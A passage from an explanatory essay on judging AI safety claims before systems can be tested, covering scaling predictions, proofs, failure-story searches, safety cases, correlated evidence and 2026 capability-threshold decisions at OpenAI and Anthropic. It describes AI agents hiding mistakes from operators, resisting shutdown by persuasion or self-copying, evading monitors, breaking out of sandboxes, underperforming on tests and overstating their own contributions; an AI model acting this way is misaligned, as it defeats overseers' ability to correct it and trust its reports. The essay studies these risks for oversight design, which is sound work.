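1. The mechanism that makes the small or partial system succeed, and a reason to think it will also be at work in the full one. The laboratory lists everything it plans to change besides size.
2. A prediction for a system of intermediate size, registered with someone outside the laboratory before the run begins.
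3. A range for that prediction, with the probability that the result will fall inside it.
4. A result that would stop the project.

The laboratory claimed that its benchmark scores would keep rising until the machine was 1,000 times the size of the prototype. Suppose that the prototype scores 40, a version three times its size scores 46, and one ten times its size scores 52. The laboratory predicts that a version thirty times the size will score 58, with a 90% chance of a score between 55 and 61. If progress has stopped at 52 and the scores vary by the same amount, there is only about a 5% chance of a score in that range. Such a score is therefore 18 times as likely if the trend continues as if it has stalled. If the laboratory had predicted a range from 50 to 66, a stalled machine would have scored within it about 86% of the time, so a score in that range would have been almost no evidence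 that the trend continues.

They also agree that a score of 52 or less will end the project, and that the funder will pay for one more run if the score is between 52 and 55. The laboratory must say beforehand how many combinations of settings it will try at each size, so that it can't blame poor tuning afterwards or keep tuning until it gets a good score. An early warning may also be possible if the machine learns as language models do. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss after about a third of its training.

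The memory module needs a different prediction, because the laboratory has no curve for extrapolating from one module to twelve. It could predict how much the prototype will gain from having memory and planning connected together, and agree to stop if that gain is no greater than the sum of the gains from each alone. A smaller version is much less useful for checking the promise that the finished machine will always let its operators switch it off, because the prototype may obey due to a weakness that the laboratory intends to remove.

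## Assessing a system by argument when it cannot be tested

A laboratory promises a funder that its finished machine will always let its operators switch it off. She has to decide whether to fund the machine before it exists. Even if the prototype obeyed 10,000 stop commands, that would not show that the finished machine will obey them, because it will be far more capable. To give her a reason to believe the promise now, the laboratory has to offer an argument. It can calculate what known laws permit, prove a theorem, search for ways the plan could fail, or write a safety case.

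### What known laws permit

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics allow all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to be written on the head of a pin. No laboratory could do it at the time, but a simple calculation supported the claim. A pinhead is about a sixteenth of an inch across, and one 25,000 times wider would have room for every page. The finest dots in the encyclopaedia's pictures, shrunk by the same factor, would be about 8 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Each dot would still contain roughly a thousand metal atoms, so the conclusion would hold even if the figures were fairly inaccurate.

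The engineer Eric Drexler later called this kind of work exploratory engineering. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, describe it as the study of the ultimate limits of devices that nobody has engineered yet. It proceeds in four steps:

1. State the capability and find the laws that limit it.
2. Describe a device that would have the capability, using only effects that people already understand. It can be clumsy and expensive.
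3. Calculate how well the device would work, choosing a pessimistic figure wherever the true one is uncertain.
4. If it works with plenty to spare, conclude that the capability is possible.

In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also mention scientists who studied spaceflight before Sputnik, and Alan Turing, who described what computers could and couldn't do years before anyone built one. All their examples are successes, so they don't show how often such calculations are wrong.

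The funder can use the method to look for physical obstacles. Suppose each of the 66 pairs among the twelve modules has to exchange 10 gigabytes of data a second, or 660 gigabytes a second in all. If hardware now on sale can carry ten times that, communication won't stop the machine from working, even if the real traffic is several times the laboratory's estimate. But she has learned nothing about whether the machine would be intelligent, because there is no known law for predicting how much intelligence a given arrangement of modules will produce.

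The method also suits claims that something can happen much better than claims that it can't. One clumsy design is enough to show that a capability is possible. But to support the switch-off promise, that a machine will never resist being switched off, an argument would have to rule out every way of resisting that the laws of physics allow, and there are a great many. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore use exploratory engineering mainly to find dangers. They acknowledge that applying it to mathematical models of AI stretches Drexler's definition.

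### What follows from stated assumptions

A proof derives a property from written assumptions in steps that another person or a computer can check. To use it as evidence about a real machine, someone also has to show that the machine meets the assumptions.

Suppose the laboratory puts a small controller between the machine and its power supply, and proves that the controller's program will cut the power within a second of receiving a stop signal. The proof holds only if the chip works as its manual describes and the machine has no other source of power, and an engineer can check both. But the proof shows only that the controller will cut the power once a signal arrives. It offers no protection against a machine that persuades its operators not to send one, or that has already copied itself to another computer.

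There is a much larger gap of this kind between real machines and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could describe its world and agrees with everything it has observed so far. It then scores each possible plan:

score of a plan = the sum, over all those programs, of 2^(−length of the program in bits) × the total reward the plan would earn if that program described the world

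A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simpler descriptions count for more. AIXI chooses the plan with the highest score, so by definition no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weights. Any mathematician can check this.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that an approximation can play Pac-Man and other simple games, but that some experts doubt this is a fruitful path to human-level AI. A developer who cites AIXI in support of a real machine has to show how much of the ideal agent's performance the approximation keeps, because the theorem about AIXI does not establish this.

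Theorems about models like AIXI can still be useful warnings. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their input signals, much as laboratory rats pressed a lever that stimulated their brains and neglected to eat. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace them with something more reliable.

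Bill Hibbard then showed that an agent can avoid the rats' problem under three conditions. The agent needs some prior knowledge of its environment, it must pursue a utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes) instead of a reward signal, and its designers must define that function in terms of the agent's internal model of the world. If the laboratory cites this result, the funder should ask for evidence that its machine meets all three conditions. It will be hard to check that the machine pursues such a function if it learned its goals from examples, because nobody wrote the function down.

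Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are trying to bring this kind of reasoning closer to real networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple neural network by analysing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes less computing than running the network on many random inputs. Methods like this could eventually help with rare failures, which repeated trials are very bad at ruling out, as Kaur calculated. But the algorithm's accuracy is an average over many possible settings of the weights, and training produces one setting that may be far from typical.

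### Searching for a story in which the plan fails

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, uses a method that requires neither a machine nor a theorem. He describes it in *My research methodology*, and it works roughly like this:

1. Think of a plausible way to train an AI so that it does what people intend.
2. Think of a story in which this training produces an AI that is badly misaligned.
3. Add details to the story. If they contradict one another or something known about the world, go back and try a different story.
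4. If the story still seems plausible, change the training method or add an assumption, and start again.

Suppose the laboratory plans to reward its machine for obeying stop commands. The funder might imagine a machine that obeys every command it receives, but has also learned that it finishes more tasks when its operators see nothing worrying. It hides its mistakes, so they never send a stop command. This story is consistent with the training and with 10,000 successful tests. The laboratory might respond by adding a monitor that doesn't rely on the machine's reports, and the funder would then look for a story in which the monitor fails.

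The method takes little effort, and a single story can expose a gap that would otherwise take years to appear. Christiano also likes it because he can work with simple or extreme cases, where a good training method should still succeed, and doesn't need to know what future AI will look like.

But a plausible story of failure can be very improbable. The funder wouldn't reject a memory module just because she could imagine it failing. The standard makes sense for failures so serious that even a small chance matters, and Christiano uses it for what he calls "egregious misalignment".

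Surviving the search is weak evidence that a plan is safe, because the searchers have considered only the failure stories they could think of. Christiano guesses there is a 25 to 50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can come up with a plausible failure story, though such a strategy could still fail.

Trying many plans makes this worse. Suppose one plan in 100 is sound, and the searchers find a failure story for 90% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 plans, about ten unsound ones will survive along with the sound one, so a surviving plan has only about a 9% chance of being sound. That is much better than 1%, but still too low to justify switching on a dangerous machine.

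### Building a safety case

In a safety case, the developer has to put the whole argument in one place. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries and that each one covers a system in a given context. Context matters because a system may be safe in a locked laboratory but unsafe on the internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so.

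A developer builds the argument by stating a top claim, splitting it into sub-claims, explaining why the sub-claims would be enough to establish it, and attaching evidence to each. Someone else then looks for mistakes and omissions.

The laboratory can do this for the pilot, though not yet for its finished machine. Suppose its top claim is that, during the pilot, the operators can stop the prototype before it damages anything outside the laboratory.

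| Sub-claim | Evidence | How the funder can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller cuts the power within a second of a stop signal | A proof and 10,000 trials | By testing |
| The prototype can't alter the controller | Outside engineers tried to and failed | By testing, and by judging what they didn't try |
| No copy of the prototype is running elsewhere | Network records | By testing, if the records are complete |
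| Monitors give a warning at least a minute before any damage | Staged incidents | By testing, and by judging how realistic the incidents were |
| The operators send the signal within 30 seconds of a warning | Unannounced drills | By testing, and by judging how they would behave in a real emergency |

The sub-claims are supposed to be enough because together they imply that the power will be off before the minute is up. The operators need at most 30 seconds and the controller needs one second.

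The table still has a gap. The prototype might leave an ordinary program on somebody else's computer, set to do damage a week later. The program isn't a copy of the prototype, and it would keep working after the prototype's power was cut. A developer who wants to go ahead with a project will naturally look for evidence for the sub-claims in the table, and may not notice that one is missing. Before reading the evidence, the funder should therefore ask a critic to search for failure stories.

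This safety case relies entirely on controlling the prototype. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence: training the model not to try to cause harm, and using measures such as monitoring and access control to limit the damage if it does. If the finished machine can outwit its monitors, the laboratory will have to rely much more on claims about what the machine is trying to do, which are harder to test.

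### Reading an argument premise by premise

Any of these arguments can fail because one premise is false, so the funder can read them all in the same way.

1. **Write down the conclusion and every premise.** She includes unstated ones, such as "staged incidents resemble real ones".
2. **Sort the premises.** She marks each one as something a test can settle or something people must judge.
3. **Find the premise that carries the conclusion.** She imagines each premise being false in turn and asks how much of the conclusion would be left. She looks hardest at premises that matter a great deal and have little support.
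4. **Estimate how likely each premise is.** She assumes that the earlier ones are true when she estimates the next, then multiplies the results.
5. **Look for shared assumptions.** She asks whether one mistake could make several premises false.

The claim about the monitors probably deserves the most attention in the pilot's safety case. If they miss a harmful action, the operators have no reason to press the button, however well the controller works. The evidence for this claim is also limited to incidents that someone thought to stage.

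Suppose the funder gives each of the five sub-claims a 90% chance of being true. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The laboratory could therefore be confident about every row of the table and still have about a 41% chance of being wrong about at least one.

The chance of damage may be lower than 41%, since the prototype may be harmless for reasons outside the argument. If the top claim would still be true half the time when a sub-claim failed, its overall chance of being true would be about 80%.

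Correlation between the sub-claims changes the 59% chance that all five are true. The chance rises to 90% if the sub-claims are always true or false together, and drops to 50% if no two are ever false at the same time. Some positive correlation seems likely here, because a prototype clever enough to alter the controller might also be clever enough to avoid the monitors.

For backup measures, correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose the laboratory has five safeguards, any one of which would be enough to prevent damage, and each has a 10% chance of failing. All five will fail together once in 100,000 times if they fail independently, but once in ten times if they all have the same weakness.

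| | Independent | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that five premises are all true, at 90% each | 59% | 90% |
| Chance that five safeguards all fail, at 10% each | 0.001% | 10% |

The funder therefore needs to know whether the laboratory's argument is a chain of premises that must all be true or several separate reasons for the same conclusion. Separate reasons could be much less convincing than they look if they share a weakness.

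### How sound results can produce a misleading assessment

Bowkis and colleagues focus mostly on separate reasons for the same conclusion. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to align the next generation of agents. At each stage, people and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next agent isn't scheming. This could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is sabotaging the work and every result in it is sound.

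Nobody can safely measure a property such as scheming directly, so researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, models with planted faults, and signals from inside the network. They then have to judge what the results imply about the AI's behaviour in use. This judgement has no clear right answer to check against, and experts may all make the same mistake. For example, an experiment can measure honesty in a test correctly and still mislead researchers about scheming.

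Different pieces of evidence can also share the same error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. The risk seems low if the papers are treated as independent. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the true risk is much higher.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the funder initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is scheming. Each paper reports a different test, which an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. Now suppose the tests all depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%,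 roughly a hundred times higher.

Ninety more papers with the same assumption would hardly change that figure, but one more test of the same strength that didn't rely on the assumption would halve it. The funder should therefore pay for different kinds of evidence before more of the same, as with a panel of experts.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated when AI agents do the research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Training may also reward agents for work that human reviewers approve of, in which case the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Shared errors can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable.

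Choosing a few key papers would make the assessment simpler, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues think techniques from other fields, such as networks that map which pieces of evidence depend on one another, may help. These networks can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

They haven't shown how often this happens. Nobody has measured how strongly errors in alignment research are correlated, and the agents in the plan could be good at finding one another's mistakes. But the argument does show that the number of favourable results is a poor guide to how safe a system is.

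### The case for writing safety cases anyway

An unwritten judgement can contain the same shared errors, but they are harder for others to find. If a safety case lists its assumptions next to its evidence, a critic can see when ten results depend on the same theory, and which claims the developer has to revisit if that theory fails. This makes safety cases useful even when nobody trusts the final probability.

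In September 2026 OpenAI adopted this approach for part of its work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

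The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. A developer who followed all of them would still need another argument before releasing the model.

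Some of the rules address the weaknesses of safety cases. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety rules for AI training"), someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The developer must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

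The dissent is probably the most valuable of these rules, because its author has a reason to look for missing sub-claims. But a colleague at the same company may share the team's assumptions, so an outsider would be better. The vetoes have a similar weakness, since all the reviewers belong to senior management. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He thinks following all the guidelines would be a huge improvement on current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries that going through risks one by one misses any that nobody has listed.

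OpenAI had already seen a premise fail in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) alone. OpenAI says it has now introduced safety cases and uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. The earlier calculation about backups also applies to these layers, because a model that can escape from a sandbox may also know how to avoid a monitor. OpenAI therefore needs evidence that each layer works and that the layers don't fail together.

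### Could people correct the first mistake?

How much confidence an argument must provide depends on what happens if it is wrong. Later experiments corrected the physicists who believed in the aether, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that a mistaken assessment by alignment researchers could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI and discover the error too late.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers some support for learning from mistakes, because people noticed a problem, stopped the work and changed the system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It also extended its monitoring and told staff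 to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

But the repair was incomplete. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") describes a training task in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot. Mowshowitz dates this to September, after the first round of changes. OpenAI found out and paused again. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned soon afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting larger as systems become more capable.

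These incidents show that people can correct some mistakes with present models, but the dispute is about much more capable ones. To correct a mistake, people have to notice it while they can still stop the system and repair the damage. A more capable system might hide what it had done, act before anyone could respond, or cause harm that nobody could undo. Bowkis and colleagues point out that present models are often easy to catch because they write down what they intend to do. A developer who relies on this has to show that it will still be true of the next model.

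OpenAI has relied heavily on trial and error, but it accepts part of the argument, that at some stage people need good evidence of safety before they proceed. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports the company's warning that AI which improves itself without enough safeguards could advance faster than people can understand or supervise. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says for the company that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

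One compromise is to advance in small steps, so that each system resembles the last and its faults are likely to be familiar. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that, if the gap between generations stays small, each agent may be able to help align its successor. This approach depends on no dangerous ability appearing suddenly. An undetected error could also carry over, since each generation helps to assess the next.

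A simple formula shows how much the disagreement matters:

chance of a disaster nobody can undo = chance of a serious fault × chance that people fail to correct it in time

Suppose the funder will accept a one in 1,000 chance of such a disaster. Suppose also that the laboratory's argument has five independent premises, and the machine has a serious fault if any of them is false.

| Chance that people would correct the fault in time | Highest acceptable chance of a fault | Confidence she needs in each premise |
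|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 97.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 99.96% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 99.98% |

A good argument is enough if people would almost certainly correct a fault, but if they would correct it only half the time, the laboratory needs near certainty about every premise, which expert judgement can't provide for a machine nobody has built. In the pilot, the funder can partly test how likely correction is by running drills in which the operators have to notice a planted fault, stop the prototype and restore an earlier version. For the finished machine, she should ask the laboratory to work in small stages so that the operators can repeat the drills before each increase in capability. If they start to miss the planted faults, she should stop the increases, even if the laboratory's argument still looks sound.

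## Reaching a decision when tests and judgement are both incomplete

The funder and the laboratory can agree on the drills, and on the result that will stop the work, before anyone knows how the machine will perform. The largest AI developers have made similar promises, which they call capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, and the precautions the developer promises to take once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

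Somebody then has to decide whether a particular model has reached the level, often within weeks and without a test that settles the question.

### Why failing a test can settle more than passing it

Developers often start with a test that is easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't attack software through a published flaw, for example, is unlikely to break into a bank by discovering new ones. If the model fails, the developer can rule out the danger, but if it passes, the developer has learned much less, because many harmless models would pass too.

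Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a test 98% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time. Failing the test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%, but passing raises it only to about 15%.

A failure is this reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. If weak prompts or deliberate underperformance would make a dangerous model fail 30% of the time, a model that fails still has about an 8% chance of being dangerous.

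As models improve, more harmless ones pass the test, until it no longer rules anything out. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* describes this happening with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one test, the model had to make a program run faster. The threshold was a 100-fold speed-up, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. With one experimental setup, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up. Anthropic acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone" where it could no longer straightforwardly rule out the danger.

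A developer in this position can still act sensibly by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. If precautions would prevent the harm, they are worth taking when

chance of danger > cost of needless precautions / (cost of needless precautions + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger would do nine times as much harm as needless precautions, the developer should act when the chance of danger is above 10%. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%. In both cases, the developer should treat a model with a 15% chance of being dangerous as dangerous, even though it is probably harmless.

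### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed this logic in August 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

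OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and continued testing.

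Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the model had reached the level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that these flaws had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were all in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

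In assessments led by experts, Astra also built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

A working attack is very strong evidence of an ability, but the Critical level refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system. Its conclusion that Astra could do the same to many others was a judgement. That judgement seems reasonable, and if it was wrong, the main harm was some unnecessary delay.

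The decision to release Astra depended on a different judgement, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker making five independent attempts would have about a 36% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also relied on software that blocks harmful requests, monitoring, and restricting the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers.

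### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Declaring that a model has a dangerous ability is easier than declaring that it lacks one. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic twice had to declare that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds are CB-1, for help with making known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. On the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It also had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Whether those weaknesses would stop a model from replacing scarce experts is a matter of judgement.

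Comparing a new model with the last one saves a lot of work, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. Small improvements also add up. If ten successive models each improve on the last by 5%, the tenth is about 63% better than the starting point. A developer should therefore compare each model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

The other decision was about AI research. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's research staff, and that the company's measurements did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that outside testing was consistent with this conclusion.

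The outside testers included METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, gave it five tasks and was not paid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR said it was not trying to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds, so "consistent with" is about as much as its results could support.

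| Decision | What tests measured | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Astra has reached the Critical cyber level | Attacks on recent flaws, a browser and an operating system | That success would extend to many critical systems |
| Opus 5.5 can't do enough to help make new weapons | Scores close to those of Mythos 5.1 | That the remaining weaknesses are disqualifying |
| AI has not doubled Anthropic's pace of research | Benchmark scores over time, and METR's five tasks | How much of any speed-up is due to AI, and whether it will last |

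Six weeks later, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, in which it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") gives the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration, but considered this share very uncertain.

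These figures don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4. The answer depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused, which no benchmark measures. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

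The September decision may still have been reasonable when Anthropic made it, since METR's estimate included newer, unreleased models. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration at that time. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

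METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish argued that publishing it would have given competitors a guide to going faster. That is a sensible reason to keep some details secret, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

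### Asking the staff

When the tests stopped being informative in February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey for its *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The company asked 16 of its staff whether better software and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none thought so.

Even if the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, this result would be compatible with about 17% of them thinking that the model could do it. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it would not reduce the errors that staff share, and they all work for the company that wants to release the model. Bowkis and colleagues treat a staff survey as an implicit safety assessment, so it is important to know what the staff considered before they answered.

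METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on a staff survey. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially and dangerously long before it replaced a researcher. By November, METR was estimating that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

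METR wrote that if it had seen only the report's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz similarly supported the release but thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down.

People also find it hard to tell how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called these polls very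 weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

The second problem could explain much of the gap between 12 and 2. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at work that used to take up 60% of a project, and the other 40% is spent waiting for training runs, which take as long as before. The project now takes 45% of its original time, so it is only about 2.2 times as fast. A survey should therefore ask about finished projects and compare the answers with dated records.

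### An index that uses AI to rate AI's work

Anthropic also tried to replace opinions with records when it introduced its R&D Automation Index in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5.

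Anthropic's own models made these ratings by reading internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method.

Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work. If the rater missed a tenth of that work and wrongly added a tenth of the rest, the index would still show 26%. This error could not explain the whole rise if it were constant, because it would have made the February figure at least 10%. An error that grew over the six months could explain more of the rise. For instance, if agents now write more of the records and describe their own contributions generously, the rater may give them too much credit.

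Anthropic could check this by having people outside the company rate 400 randomly chosen records without seeing the model's ratings. That would estimate the share to within about four percentage points. The check would also have to cover records from February to show whether the error had changed. Even a perfectly accurate index would measure who does the work, not how fast the research is going.

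### Naming someone else to decide

The terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once depended on whether AGI existed, because in 2019 OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the definition of AGI changed. OpenAI's charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was too vague for a contract worth billions. A later agreement reportedly defined it as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that figure, but a company could earn it with narrow software, or build a general machine that loses money.

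In October 2025 the two companies chose to rely on expert judgement instead. OpenAI announced that if it declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. The panel could only respond to a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled when the question came up.

The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention a panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Nobody had found a good test for AGI, but the companies no longer needed one because the payments and the licence now had fixed end dates.

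The European Union has to decide which models are the most capable, because it wants stricter rules for them. Article 51 of its AI Act sets out two ways to class a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also decide to add a model, sometimes after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as benchmark results, model size and number of users.

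Developers can apply the compute rule before they build anything. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the limit. The number of operations is a poor measure of danger, since a small model can be good at designing weapons and a large one can be harmless. The Commission can add dangerous models that fall below the limit, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

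| | Who decides | Conflict of interest | Cost of a mistake | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's cyber level | OpenAI, advised by a group of its own leaders | A higher level delays the product | Severe attacks, or months of delay | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Opus 5.5's thresholds | Anthropic, using some outside tests | A crossed threshold makes release harder | Catastrophic misuse or runaway research, or costly safeguards | Nobody outside Anthropic |
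| AGI under the 2025 contract | A panel, once OpenAI declared AGI | Both companies stood to gain or lose money | Valuable rights go to the wrong company | Neither company announced a way to appeal |
| Systemic risk in the EU | The European Commission | It sells no models, but faces political pressure | A risky model escapes the rules, or a harmless one has to follow them | The developer, to the Commission and then the courts |

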